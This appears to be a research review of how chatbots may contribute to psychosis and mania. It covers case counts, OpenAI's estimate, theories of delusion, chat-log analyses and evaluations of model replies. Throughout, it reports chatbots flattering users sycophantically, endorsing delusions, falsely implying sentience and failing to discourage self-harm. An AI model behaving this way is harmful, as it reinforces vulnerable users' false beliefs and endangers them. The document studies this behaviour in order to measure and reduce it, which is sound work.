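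### When the cases began

Cases became more frequent in all three collections, possibly because chatbots became more sycophantic. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with about 16 if cases had been spread evenly over the study period. Most of the 86 dated accounts from the Human Line Project put the start of the harm between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic.

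There are simpler explanations for the increase. Many more people were using chatbots by 2025, and Østergaard thinks the rise in the Danish notes is partly due to greater awareness among staff. The Human Line Project's form opened in August 2025, so it probably attracted people whose troubles were recent. To separate the effect of a particular model from these trends, researchers would need to know how many people used each model and for how long.

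### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI can search all its users' conversations for signs of illness, including those of people who never see a doctor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and about 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the percentage of users had stayed the same, at least 700,000 people a week would have shown such signs.

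OpenAI based its estimate of 700,000 on what people write, and a message usually can't show when an illness began, so the figure is not a count of new illnesses. If schizophrenia and related disorders are as common among ChatGPT's users as among adults in general, about ten million of a billion users would have one, and people who were already ill could easily account for all 700,000.

The estimate also can't be converted into a yearly total. A person who is unwell for three months may show signs in a dozen separate weeks, so adding up the weeks would count the same people many times.

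The signs also don't always mean that someone is ill. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and because the signs are so rare, even a small error rate can change the estimate a lot. Some people with psychosis will also write nothing that reveals it. OpenAI warned that the figure might "change materially" as its methods improved and that later measurements might not be comparable. Lee was still citing the 2025 figure in November 2026.

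### What a yearly rate would require

None of these four sources measures incidence, which is the number of people who develop an illness in a given period divided by the number at risk. The two hospital studies counted patients already receiving care, some of whom had been ill for years, and neither recorded how many people in the area used chatbots.

A community survey could avoid some of these problems. Researchers would ask a random sample of adults about their chatbot use and any psychotic symptoms, then interview them again a year later. But the sample would have to be very large. If heavy use set off psychosis in one person in 10,000 each year, a survey of 10,000 heavy users would find about one such case on average. Researchers would then have to distinguish it from the cases that would have occurred that year anyway.

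Researchers can also check whether first episodes have become more common in the whole population since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but a small effect would be hard to detect this way. Suppose the Central Denmark Region normally has 350 first episodes a year, or 25 per 100,000 people. Random variation would move the total up or down by up to 37 in most years. The Danish study found 11 patients with delusions in less than three years, or about four a year. Even if the true number were ten times as high and every case were a first episode, the increase of about 40 a year would be barely noticeable in a single year.

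By pooling several years of national data, researchers could detect a smaller rise in psychosis. But cannabis strength, migration and doctors' diagnostic habits could all change over those years, so a rise would not show that chatbots were responsible. A flat rate would rule out a large effect but not a small one.

Clinicians' impressions have the same limitation. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that the wave of patients he had expected never came. Clinicians at Vanderbilt, however, noticed enough patients to start a study, and found 28 in more than three years. Both observations are consistent with the problem being real but uncommon among people who reach psychiatric care.

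The table lists what each source counted. The last column gives the likely error in using each figure to estimate how often chatbots contribute to psychosis, or how many of those affected were newly ill.

| Source | Numerator | Denominator | Period | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt records, all cases | 28 patients whose symptoms worsened with chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | Too low: staff often do not ask about chatbots |
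| Vanderbilt records, first episodes | 17 patients | The 28 cases | Same | Probably too high: new patients have longer interviews |
| Vanderbilt records, catalysts | 3 patients | The 28 cases | Same | Unclear: raters could miss early symptoms or mistake a precipitant for an amplifier |
| Danish records | 11 patients with delusions (38 with any possible harm) | 53,974 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | Probably too low: staff rarely asked, though the criteria were loose |
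| Morrin and colleagues, earlier diagnosis | 52 people | 95 first-hand accounts | August 2025 to February 2026 | Unclear: self-selection could work either way |
| Morrin and colleagues, suspected first illness | 83 people | All 185 accounts | Same | Probably too high: relatives' form did not ask about earlier diagnoses |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) | Users active in a given week | One week; published October 2025 | Far too high as a count of new illness: includes existing illness and false alarms |

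## How could a conversation turn an unusual idea into a delusion?

A suspected trigger is more credible if there is a plausible way for it to work. Psychologists have detailed theories of how delusions form, and a chatbot could act at each stage these theories describe. Showing that this happens in real users is harder. The best direct evidence comes from the chat logs of 19 people, which researchers selected because they contained signs of delusions.

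### Three steps to a delusion

Many theories of delusion start with a change in what seems important. A grey car parked across the street, which a healthy person would barely notice, can seem meaningful to someone in early psychosis before they have any idea what it means. Psychiatrists call this change aberrant salience. In 2003 the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed that it comes from disordered release of dopamine, which normally marks events as worth attention. His theory fits the fact that stimulants, which raise dopamine, can cause delusions, while antipsychotics, which block it, reduce them.

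The person then looks for an explanation and may decide the car belongs to someone who is following them. People with delusions tend to settle on an explanation quickly, a bias called jumping to conclusions. In the usual test, a researcher draws beads one at a time from a hidden jar, and the participant decides which of two colours is more common in it. People with delusions more often decide after only one or two beads. Augustin and colleagues describe another bias, overmentalizing, or seeing intentions behind events that have none.

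A false explanation becomes a delusion only if reality testing fails. Reality testing means checking a belief against evidence and other people's views. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) summarises research in which people prone to delusions had trouble taking in evidence against a belief that was still forming. For example, someone who suspects that a grey car is following them may decide, when the car is missing one morning, that the driver has realised he was seen.

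A more general theory, predictive coding, covers all three steps. Harding, Wolpe and colleagues (2024) explain in *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and adjusts its predictions when they are wrong. A delusion could form if the brain gives too much weight to unimportant evidence, or too little to evidence that its prediction was wrong.

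Some researchers think these theories make delusions sound too much like faulty reasoning. The University of Birmingham's *Psychosis patients 'living in metaphor'* describes a study in which emotion and language shaped what patients came to believe. The evidence for reasoning biases also comes mainly from studies of people who were already ill or prone to psychosis. Augustin and colleagues warn that these findings may not apply to previously healthy chatbot users, whose beliefs may develop more like those of people drawn into a conspiracy theory or a cult.

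### Where a chatbot could act

A chatbot could provide the strange event that needs explaining. Treuer and Incze's patient was a software developer with no psychiatric history who was sleeping badly. She noticed that the chatbot's replies were just what she longed to hear from her husband, and concluded that he was secretly writing them. A chatbot can also tell users that something ordinary is significant.

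A chatbot can produce an explanation for almost anything on request. According to press reports that Augustin and colleagues cite, one man asked ChatGPT to check a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, and its response identified supposed references to his mother and to intelligence agencies. The researchers call this "hyperpersonalized generation", because the chatbot uses the person's own history and ideas to add details the person had not thought of. A chatbot could do this even if it were not especially flattering.

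During reality testing, a chatbot can take the place of a friend who would have disagreed. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) describe the chatbot's replies as testimony and argue that their effect depends on how much weight users give them compared with what they already believe. They hypothesize that a warm tone, a memory of earlier conversations and long, confident answers all increase this weight, and that people with high dopamine activity, for instance because of medication, are easier to sway.

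### Two accounts of how a belief grows

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user and a chatbot may strengthen the same belief in each other's messages, a process it calls bidirectional belief amplification. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, so the user's earlier messages affect the next one. Suppose a man writes that his colleagues left him out of lunch on purpose, and a sycophantic chatbot agrees that it sounds deliberate. He becomes more certain and says so, and the chatbot's next reply continues a more paranoid conversation.

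People contribute to this loop by preferring information that fits what they already think (confirmation bias) and by treating the chatbot as an independent person whose agreement counts as a second opinion. A chatbot may express doubt but then drop it, because language models tend to back down too easily when a user objects. Attachment can create a second loop, in which the man talks to the chatbot more and to other people less as he comes to trust it.

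Dohnány and colleagues think this can affect anyone, but think people with psychiatric conditions are at greater risk. Two of them have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics. In their only experiment, a language model played the user in 300 conversations, so it can't show how a person would respond.

Hamilton Morrin and colleagues described a slower process in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026, based on 20 cases reported in the media. According to Augustin and colleagues' summary, it moves from first use to "epistemic drift" (a gradual shift in what seems true) and then to changes in behaviour. *Delusions by design*, a 2026 conference abstract by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues on about 15 cases, lists three common themes: a spiritual awakening or messianic mission, a sentient or god-like AI, and romantic attachment to the chatbot.

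In this account, a person begins with everyday tasks and comes to trust the chatbot because it is useful. They then raise personal or philosophical questions. The chatbot's agreement makes certain themes more prominent, which leads the person to use it more. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) quotes the researchers calling this a "slippery slope". *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sequence, in which loneliness and stress make the move to personal topics more likely.

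Most people start by using a chatbot for everyday tasks and never become delusional, so the early part of this path is weak evidence of anything. The later part is more informative because, in the reported cases, use often intensified before the person became more certain of the belief. But Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that the emerging illness may be driving the use. They conclude that current evidence shows chatbots reinforce delusional beliefs, but does not show that they cause schizophrenia in people who would not otherwise have had it.

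### A model in which a perfect reasoner goes wrong

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether either account requires a user who reasons badly. The user in their model follows Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a man has invented a theory of gravity. It is wrong, but he starts out 50% confident in it. Each round of conversation has four steps:

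1. He gives an opinion. The chance that he says the theory is right equals his current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot looks up two published measurements. Each has a 60% chance of fitting the theory if the theory is right, and a 40% chance if it is wrong.
3. The chatbot tells him about one of them.
4. He updates his confidence.

The update rule is easiest to write with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the theory is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

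A measurement that fits the theory multiplies the man's odds that it is true by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and one that doesn't fit divides them by 1.5. He starts at even odds, so one favourable report takes him to 60% confidence, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. Once he has heard 12 more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, he is over 99% confident, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

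They define sycophancy, π, as the share of rounds in which the chatbot says whatever best supports the opinion the man just gave, even if it has to invent a result. In the other rounds, it picks a measurement at random and reports it truthfully. The chatbot isn't trying to convince him of anything in particular. As a rough guide, they cite a study that put π at 50% to 70% for several leading models.

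If π is zero, only 40% of the reports favour the wrong theory, so his confidence in it tends to fall, and his chance of ever reaching 99% is under 1%. If π is 100%, the chatbot confirms whatever he says. Any early lean then reinforces itself, and he becomes certain of the wrong answer half the time and of the right answer the other half. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. Even when π was 10%, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

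The man does the arithmetic correctly, but he wrongly assumes that the chatbot chose its evidence without regard to his opinion, so he counts his own view, repeated back to him, as new information. In another set of simulations, a chatbot made false claims at random, whatever the user had said. This also caused some spirals, but fewer than sycophancy did at every level, so agreement did harm beyond that of false information alone.

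### Two remedies that only partly work

Chandra and colleagues found that stopping the chatbot from inventing things reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because a truthful chatbot can still select which facts to mention.

In the gravity example, if the man says his theory is right, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two measurements fits it, and a fully sycophantic chatbot will report that one. If he says it is wrong, his chance of hearing a favourable result drops to 16%. At 50% confidence he gives each opinion equally often, so 40% of reports are favourable, the same as with an impartial chatbot. At 77% confidence he usually says the theory is right, and 53% are favourable. At that level or above, true reports are more likely to strengthen his false belief than to weaken it. If the conversation has no time limit, he has about a 15% chance of reaching 99% confidence,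 even though the chatbot never tells him anything false.

The other remedy is to warn users. In this version, the man knows how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but not how sycophantic his own is, so he estimates π along with the truth of his theory. Warnings greatly reduced spirals. With a chatbot that invents evidence, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, they declined, because a chatbot that agrees with everything is easy to spot. A truthful sycophantic chatbot is harder to detect, and it caused more spirals among warned users than one that invented evidence.

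In the model, however, a warning removes most of the risk. A perfect reasoner who starts at 50% confidence in a falsehood and understands the source correctly can reach 99% only about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy he thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase in risk matters when a billion people use the product. Real users may also benefit less from a warning. Allan Brooks, one of the people suing OpenAI, came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but his delusion continued.

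### What the model leaves out

The model explains how someone could become confident in a false belief, but not how that belief could become a delusion, which would persist despite strong evidence against it. In the model, the man would still give up his theory if he heard enough evidence against it.

It also starts with an idea that the user thinks is as likely as not. Few people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are a prophet. If the man's starting confidence were one in a million, he would need 46 more favourable reports than unfavourable ones to reach 99%. He would also mention the idea only once in a million messages, so the chatbot would have almost nothing to agree with. Something else must first make a bizarre idea seem likely, and aberrant salience is one candidate.

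The man also has no other source of evidence, such as friends or his own observations. Every user in the model is equally vulnerable, so it can't explain why most people who talk to sycophantic chatbots stay well. It doesn't include hallucinations, mood or sleep. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only belief, and that real cases often involve excessive use and withdrawal from other people.

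An older model by Adams and colleagues, which Morrin and colleagues describe, comes closer to reproducing the fixity of a delusion. In it, a simulated person decided how far to trust an adviser. When the adviser was trustworthy only some of the time, the simulated person was more likely to form beliefs that were false, certain and resistant to correction. Chatbots may be advisers of this kind, because they are right often enough to earn trust.

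### What real chat logs contain

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them, or from their families. The researchers found participants through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Nine people's logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine people's involved discussions of whether AI is sentient.

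The researchers drew up 28 features to look for and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, check every message for them. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It found that:

- 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking;
- more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic;
- 37.5% of the chatbots' messages gave the user or their ideas grand significance;
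- 21.2% of the chatbots' messages implied that the chatbot was sentient.

The overall figure for sycophancy is hard to interpret because it includes messages that only summarise what the user said, which a good listener also does. The figure for grand significance is more informative. The chatbots often rephrased an idea, told the user it was unique, and extended it into something with vast implications.

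Conversations with flattery and attachment also tended to be longer. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. These figures do not show that romantic replies kept users talking, because long conversations may simply be the ones in which people become attached.

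The main weakness of Moore and colleagues' study is that it has no comparison group. They left out logs that showed no delusions, and they had no logs from heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots flattered those users just as much, flattery alone would be a poor explanation for who becomes delusional.

Augustin and colleagues describe an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The main source of this potential was sycophantic agreement, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Users often asked for agreement but rarely used the chatbot to test their beliefs.

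### The chatbot's influence on itself

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied who was influencing whom in what appear to be the same 19 logs. A language model labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers then modelled how each delusional message changed the odds that later messages would also be delusional. A message's influence fades over time, but if another delusional message arrives before that influence is gone, their effects add together. The model has four pathways because the user and the chatbot can each influence their own later messages and the other's. In the table, an odds multiplier of 2 means that the odds of a delusional message double. The multipliers are converted from the study's average coefficients.

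| Pathway | Odds multiplier for the next message | Turns until half the influence is gone | Average multiplier from all earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| User to self | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot to self | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but that effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The strongest influence overall was the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier statements, probably because those statements are part of the text it is continuing. A claim it made ten messages ago still affects what it writes, so it could keep a delusion going after the user had moved on to something else.

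This pathway is missing from Chandra and colleagues' model, in which the chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion. If Mehta and colleagues are right, chatbots would need to be able to abandon a mistaken line of thought, as well as being less eager to agree.

A version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fitted the logs much worse. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have developed the same way without them. But the result shows only that delusional messages from the chatbot helped predict later ones from the user, and some other influence could produce the same pattern. For example, if a conversation stays on one delusional topic for an hour, both sides' messages will predict each other, whoever is responsible.

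The labelling may also have exaggerated the links. The language model labelled each message using the three previous ones as context, so a delusional reply could make the user's next message look more delusional than it was. About a third of the user messages it labelled as delusional were not delusional according to most human raters.

The model also can't show how a belief builds up over weeks, because the influences in it fade within a few turns and it resets at the start of each conversation. It measures what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it. Some conversations seem to have begun as role-play or fiction and only later became sincere, and the logs can't show exactly when.

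### GPT-4o and the April 2025 update

In Moore and colleagues' study, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, although the researchers could not identify which model nine of the 19 people used.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Users posted examples of it praising absurd and dangerous plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other results looked good.

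The update was in use too briefly to explain delusions that developed over weeks or months. It is better evidence that training on users' approval can make a model sycophantic. GPT-4o itself remained in use after OpenAI withdrew the update. GPT-5 replaced it as ChatGPT's standard model in August 2025, but OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days because many of them missed it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

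GPT-4o accounted for a large share of the logs, but it was also the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, so its share does not prove that it was more dangerous than other models. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 chats, which made up 11.8% of the total, but they had too little data to compare the two models. They stopped collecting logs in January 2026, so their results may not apply to models released since then.

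### Lost sleep, isolation and elation

A chatbot could also contribute to psychosis without persuading the user of anything. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists sleep disturbance and social withdrawal as possible routes. But six of the seven articles it found on AI psychosis were conceptual, so the case for these routes depends mostly on what researchers know about psychosis in general.

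Sleep loss is the better supported of the two, because experiments show it can cause psychotic symptoms. Morrin and colleagues report that night-time use and short sleep often accompany a growing delusion. Moderate sleep loss made volunteers more paranoid but not more grandiose, so it is a better explanation for a fear of surveillance than for a belief that one has solved physics. It could still lead to the second kind of belief by first bringing on mania.

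Withdrawal matters because other people are an important check on whether a person's beliefs match reality. Chatbots may especially appeal to people with social anxiety, since a chatbot won't reject them. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies in which heavy use was associated with greater loneliness and isolation. A small group of the most isolated users accounted for most of this association, and they may have been lonely before they started using chatbots.

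A chatbot could worsen mania by matching the person's mood. Someone becoming manic writes quickly, has many ideas and feels that all of them are brilliant. A chatbot can answer every message with equal enthusiasm, even at four in the morning. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies affected users' moods. If this also happens in early mania, enthusiastic replies could raise the person's mood further and encourage them to keep working instead of sleeping.

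Morrin and colleagues describe cases that fit this pattern, in which a person worked with a chatbot on a project that seemed enormously important. The person neglected food, sleep and relationships, sometimes without any clear delusion. Mania alone can make someone work obsessively through the night on a grand project, so it matters whether the chatbot's replies became more enthusiastic before the patient did or only afterwards.

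## What have experiments on people and on chatbots shown?

No researcher could ethically try to make healthy people psychotic by having them talk to a chatbot. Volunteers can take THC in a laboratory because its effects usually fade within hours, but psychosis that developed over weeks of conversation might last for months and turn out to be the start of a lasting illness. Researchers have therefore run two safer kinds of experiment. In one, ordinary people talk to an agreeable chatbot while researchers measure how certain or extreme their views become and how dependent they grow on the chatbot. In the other, researchers send chatbots messages like those a psychotic person might write, then rate the replies.

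Agreeable chatbots can make people more certain that they are right, at least for a short time. Many chatbots have also gone along with delusions, although some recent models rarely do. Neither finding shows that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone with no psychiatric history.

### Ordinary adults and agreeable chatbots

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being the person in a dispute whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a single reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone (Cheng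 and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the other chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends (0.22 to 0.75). The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where the differences in feeling in the right were 1.55 and 2.07 points. People trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Telling them that a human had written the reply made no significant difference to their judgements.

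These are substantial changes for one short conversation, but they concern beliefs that were plausible to begin with. Most people can be persuaded that they were right in a quarrel. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, because traits such as personality and attitudes to AI hardly altered the effect. That may be true of opinions about a quarrel, but it doesn't follow that anyone is susceptible to delusions.

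*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. According to Tech Policy Press, participants first stated their position on a topic such as gun control and how certain they were of it, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made them more confident. PsyPost reports that these chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average. This is the outcome closest to grandiosity in these experiments, though most healthy people already think they are better than average at something.

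A chatbot can also weaken a false belief. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed in, and talking to a chatbot lowered their belief in it. Whether a chatbot strengthens or weakens a false belief therefore depends on what it writes, which its developer can change.

### Three weeks of conversation

The reported cases usually involve weeks of use, so a single conversation is a poor test. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day.

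By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations). But they spent just as much time with other people, so the experiment did not reproduce the withdrawal that psychiatrists describe in patients.

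People's certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. The sycophantic group was more certain than the group whose chatbot challenged them, but no more certain than the neutral group. This suggests another reading of Cheng and colleagues' results on quarrels. Their comparison chatbot did not take the user's side, so some of the difference they found may have come from that chatbot lowering people's confidence rather than from the sycophantic one raising it. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no significant increase in how favourably people compared themselves with the average person.

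The result is mildly reassuring about moderate use, but we can infer little from it about the heaviest users. Participants had about ten conversations, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier ones. According to his lawyers, Allan Brooks spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT over a period as long as the experiment.

All these experiments mainly measured opinions, confidence and relationships, not paranoia or delusions. Researchers could easily measure milder forms of paranoia by adding a standard questionnaire to a study like *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). That study assigned people either to talk to the companion chatbot Replika every day or to do a comparable word task, and surveyed them every week.

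A harder problem is that psychosis is rare, which also limits community surveys. Even if sycophantic chatbots occasionally triggered it, a trial of this size would probably include no cases. The average participant would look fine, and that result would be accurate, but it wouldn't rule out rare cases.

### Replies to a single psychotic message

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026), Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages containing psychotic symptoms, based on an interview that clinicians use to assess psychosis risk, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they sent all of them to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who did not know which version had produced a reply rated it as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

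All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. With the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones (95% CI 18 to 113). The odds were 14 times as high with GPT-4o (6 to 37) and 9 times as high (4 to 21) with GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying customers. Messages that showed grandiosity or disorganised speech were more likely to get a poor reply than messages that showed other delusions.

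An odds ratio of 43 can correspond to a much smaller difference in how often poor replies occurred. If 2% of ordinary messages got a poor reply, for example, it would mean that 47% of psychotic messages did, which is about 23 times as many. The study's summary and some news reports wrongly describe poor replies as 43 times as common. The intervals around the odds ratios are also wide, and JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* notes that they overlap, so the ranking of the chatbot versions is less certain than the odds ratios alone suggest. But a separate analysis that compared the versions directly found that GPT-5 did better than the free version.

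These results are out of date. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the study appeared, and the researchers acknowledge that peer review is too slow to assess the current product. Testing with a single message is also unrealistic, because the patients in the published cases had usually exchanged hundreds or thousands.

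### Replaying real conversations

For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from the collection described earlier, covering 18 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers split the logs into 589 stretches of up to 20 messages. After each user message, they gave a newer model the real conversation so far and asked it for the next reply. They never continued the conversation from the new reply, so each test shows only what a model would write next if it took over at that point.

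A second language model, GPT-5.1, then checked each reply for 16 behaviours, using the method from the earlier study of these logs. The table shows how often four of these behaviours appeared, as a percentage of replies.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Falsely implied sentience | Gave the user or idea grand significance | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies, mostly GPT-4o | 85.4 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
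| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 22.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 33.3 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 37.4 |

The researchers chose stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so the percentages are not everyday rates. The figures for self-harm come from conversations in which the user had expressed suicidal thoughts. Choosing bad stretches explains much of the gap between the first two rows, because a model rerun on its worst moments should do better the second time. The real users' chatbots may also have had memories of earlier conversations, which the test left out. GPT-4o's second score is therefore the fairer baseline for judging newer models.

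By that standard, OpenAI's models improved greatly from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. But newer models did not always do better. Google's small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of replies, up from its predecessor's 47.7%. GPT-4o had been worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, at 18.5%. Moore and colleagues advise against comparing companies, because their models came out at different times. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

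Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer before replying made no clear difference. Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, may show why. In the reasoning it wrote out before its replies, it often treated the conversation as fiction or role-play, and therefore as permitted. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the story. A user who no longer regards the story as fiction would not see that distinction.

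### Delusion compared with distress

A chatbot might reply badly to a deluded user because the user is upset, rather than because of the delusion. To separate the two effects, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, built 30 fictional users from 40 reported cases and had a language model play each one in pairs of conversations. In both conversations, the user became more and more distressed and finally mentioned self-harm or harming someone else. The user had a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was a god, in only one of them.

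Fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the delusional conversations went along with the delusion at all. The figure was 41% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. Overall, the six models recognised distress about as well in the delusional conversations as in the others, but the weaker models were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help when a delusion was present.

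A chatbot was less likely to confirm a delusion when instructed to check for delusional beliefs and then plan its response. Instructing it to assess the user's distress before replying did not have this effect, probably because a model can detect distress and still affirm the user's explanation for it. For example, if a woman writes that an angel told her to stop eating, a sympathetic reply that treats the angel as real is still dangerous.

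### What happens as a conversation lengthens

Some chatbots become less safe as a conversation goes on. In Moore and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies when given only a short stretch of conversation, and in 41.1% when also given the 350 messages before it. Part of the rise could be because the extra messages contained more bad replies for the model to imitate. After adjustment for this, each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points. A model that does well on short tests can therefore do worse with the people who use it most.

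In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Each kind of user combined one of five conditions, including psychosis and mania, with one of six aims, such as getting agreement or getting help with a risky plan. Another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Its scores agreed only moderately with those of individual clinicians, but about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with each other.

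The chatbots did worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and their replies to these users also deteriorated fastest. The method itself produced some of that deterioration. The simulated user was instructed to steer the chatbot towards a failure, and the conversation ended once the chatbot failed, so the worst reply would often come last. The replayed conversations are better evidence on the effect of conversation length, because the user's messages stayed the same.

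The differences between models were again large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, close to the minimum. GPT-5 came second with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, had played the user and scored the replies, so Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still better than any other model's in the main test. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier.

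Luke Nicholls and colleagues tested five models with a simulated user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. They varied the length of the conversation history, testing each model at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were riskier than the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All the history came from one simulated conversation, so the ranking might have been different with another delusion.

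### A slow decline over 30 days

Most of these tests begin with an obvious delusion or reach one within a few messages, but a prodrome is slower and more ambiguous. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in late 2025 with 30 messages written as if by a stressed, isolated man who was sleeping badly. Each model received one message a day. The man began with slightly odd experiences, grew suspicious of technology and ended with psychotic ideas that included the chatbot. Four psychology students rated when each model began to treat his experiences as a possible mental health problem.

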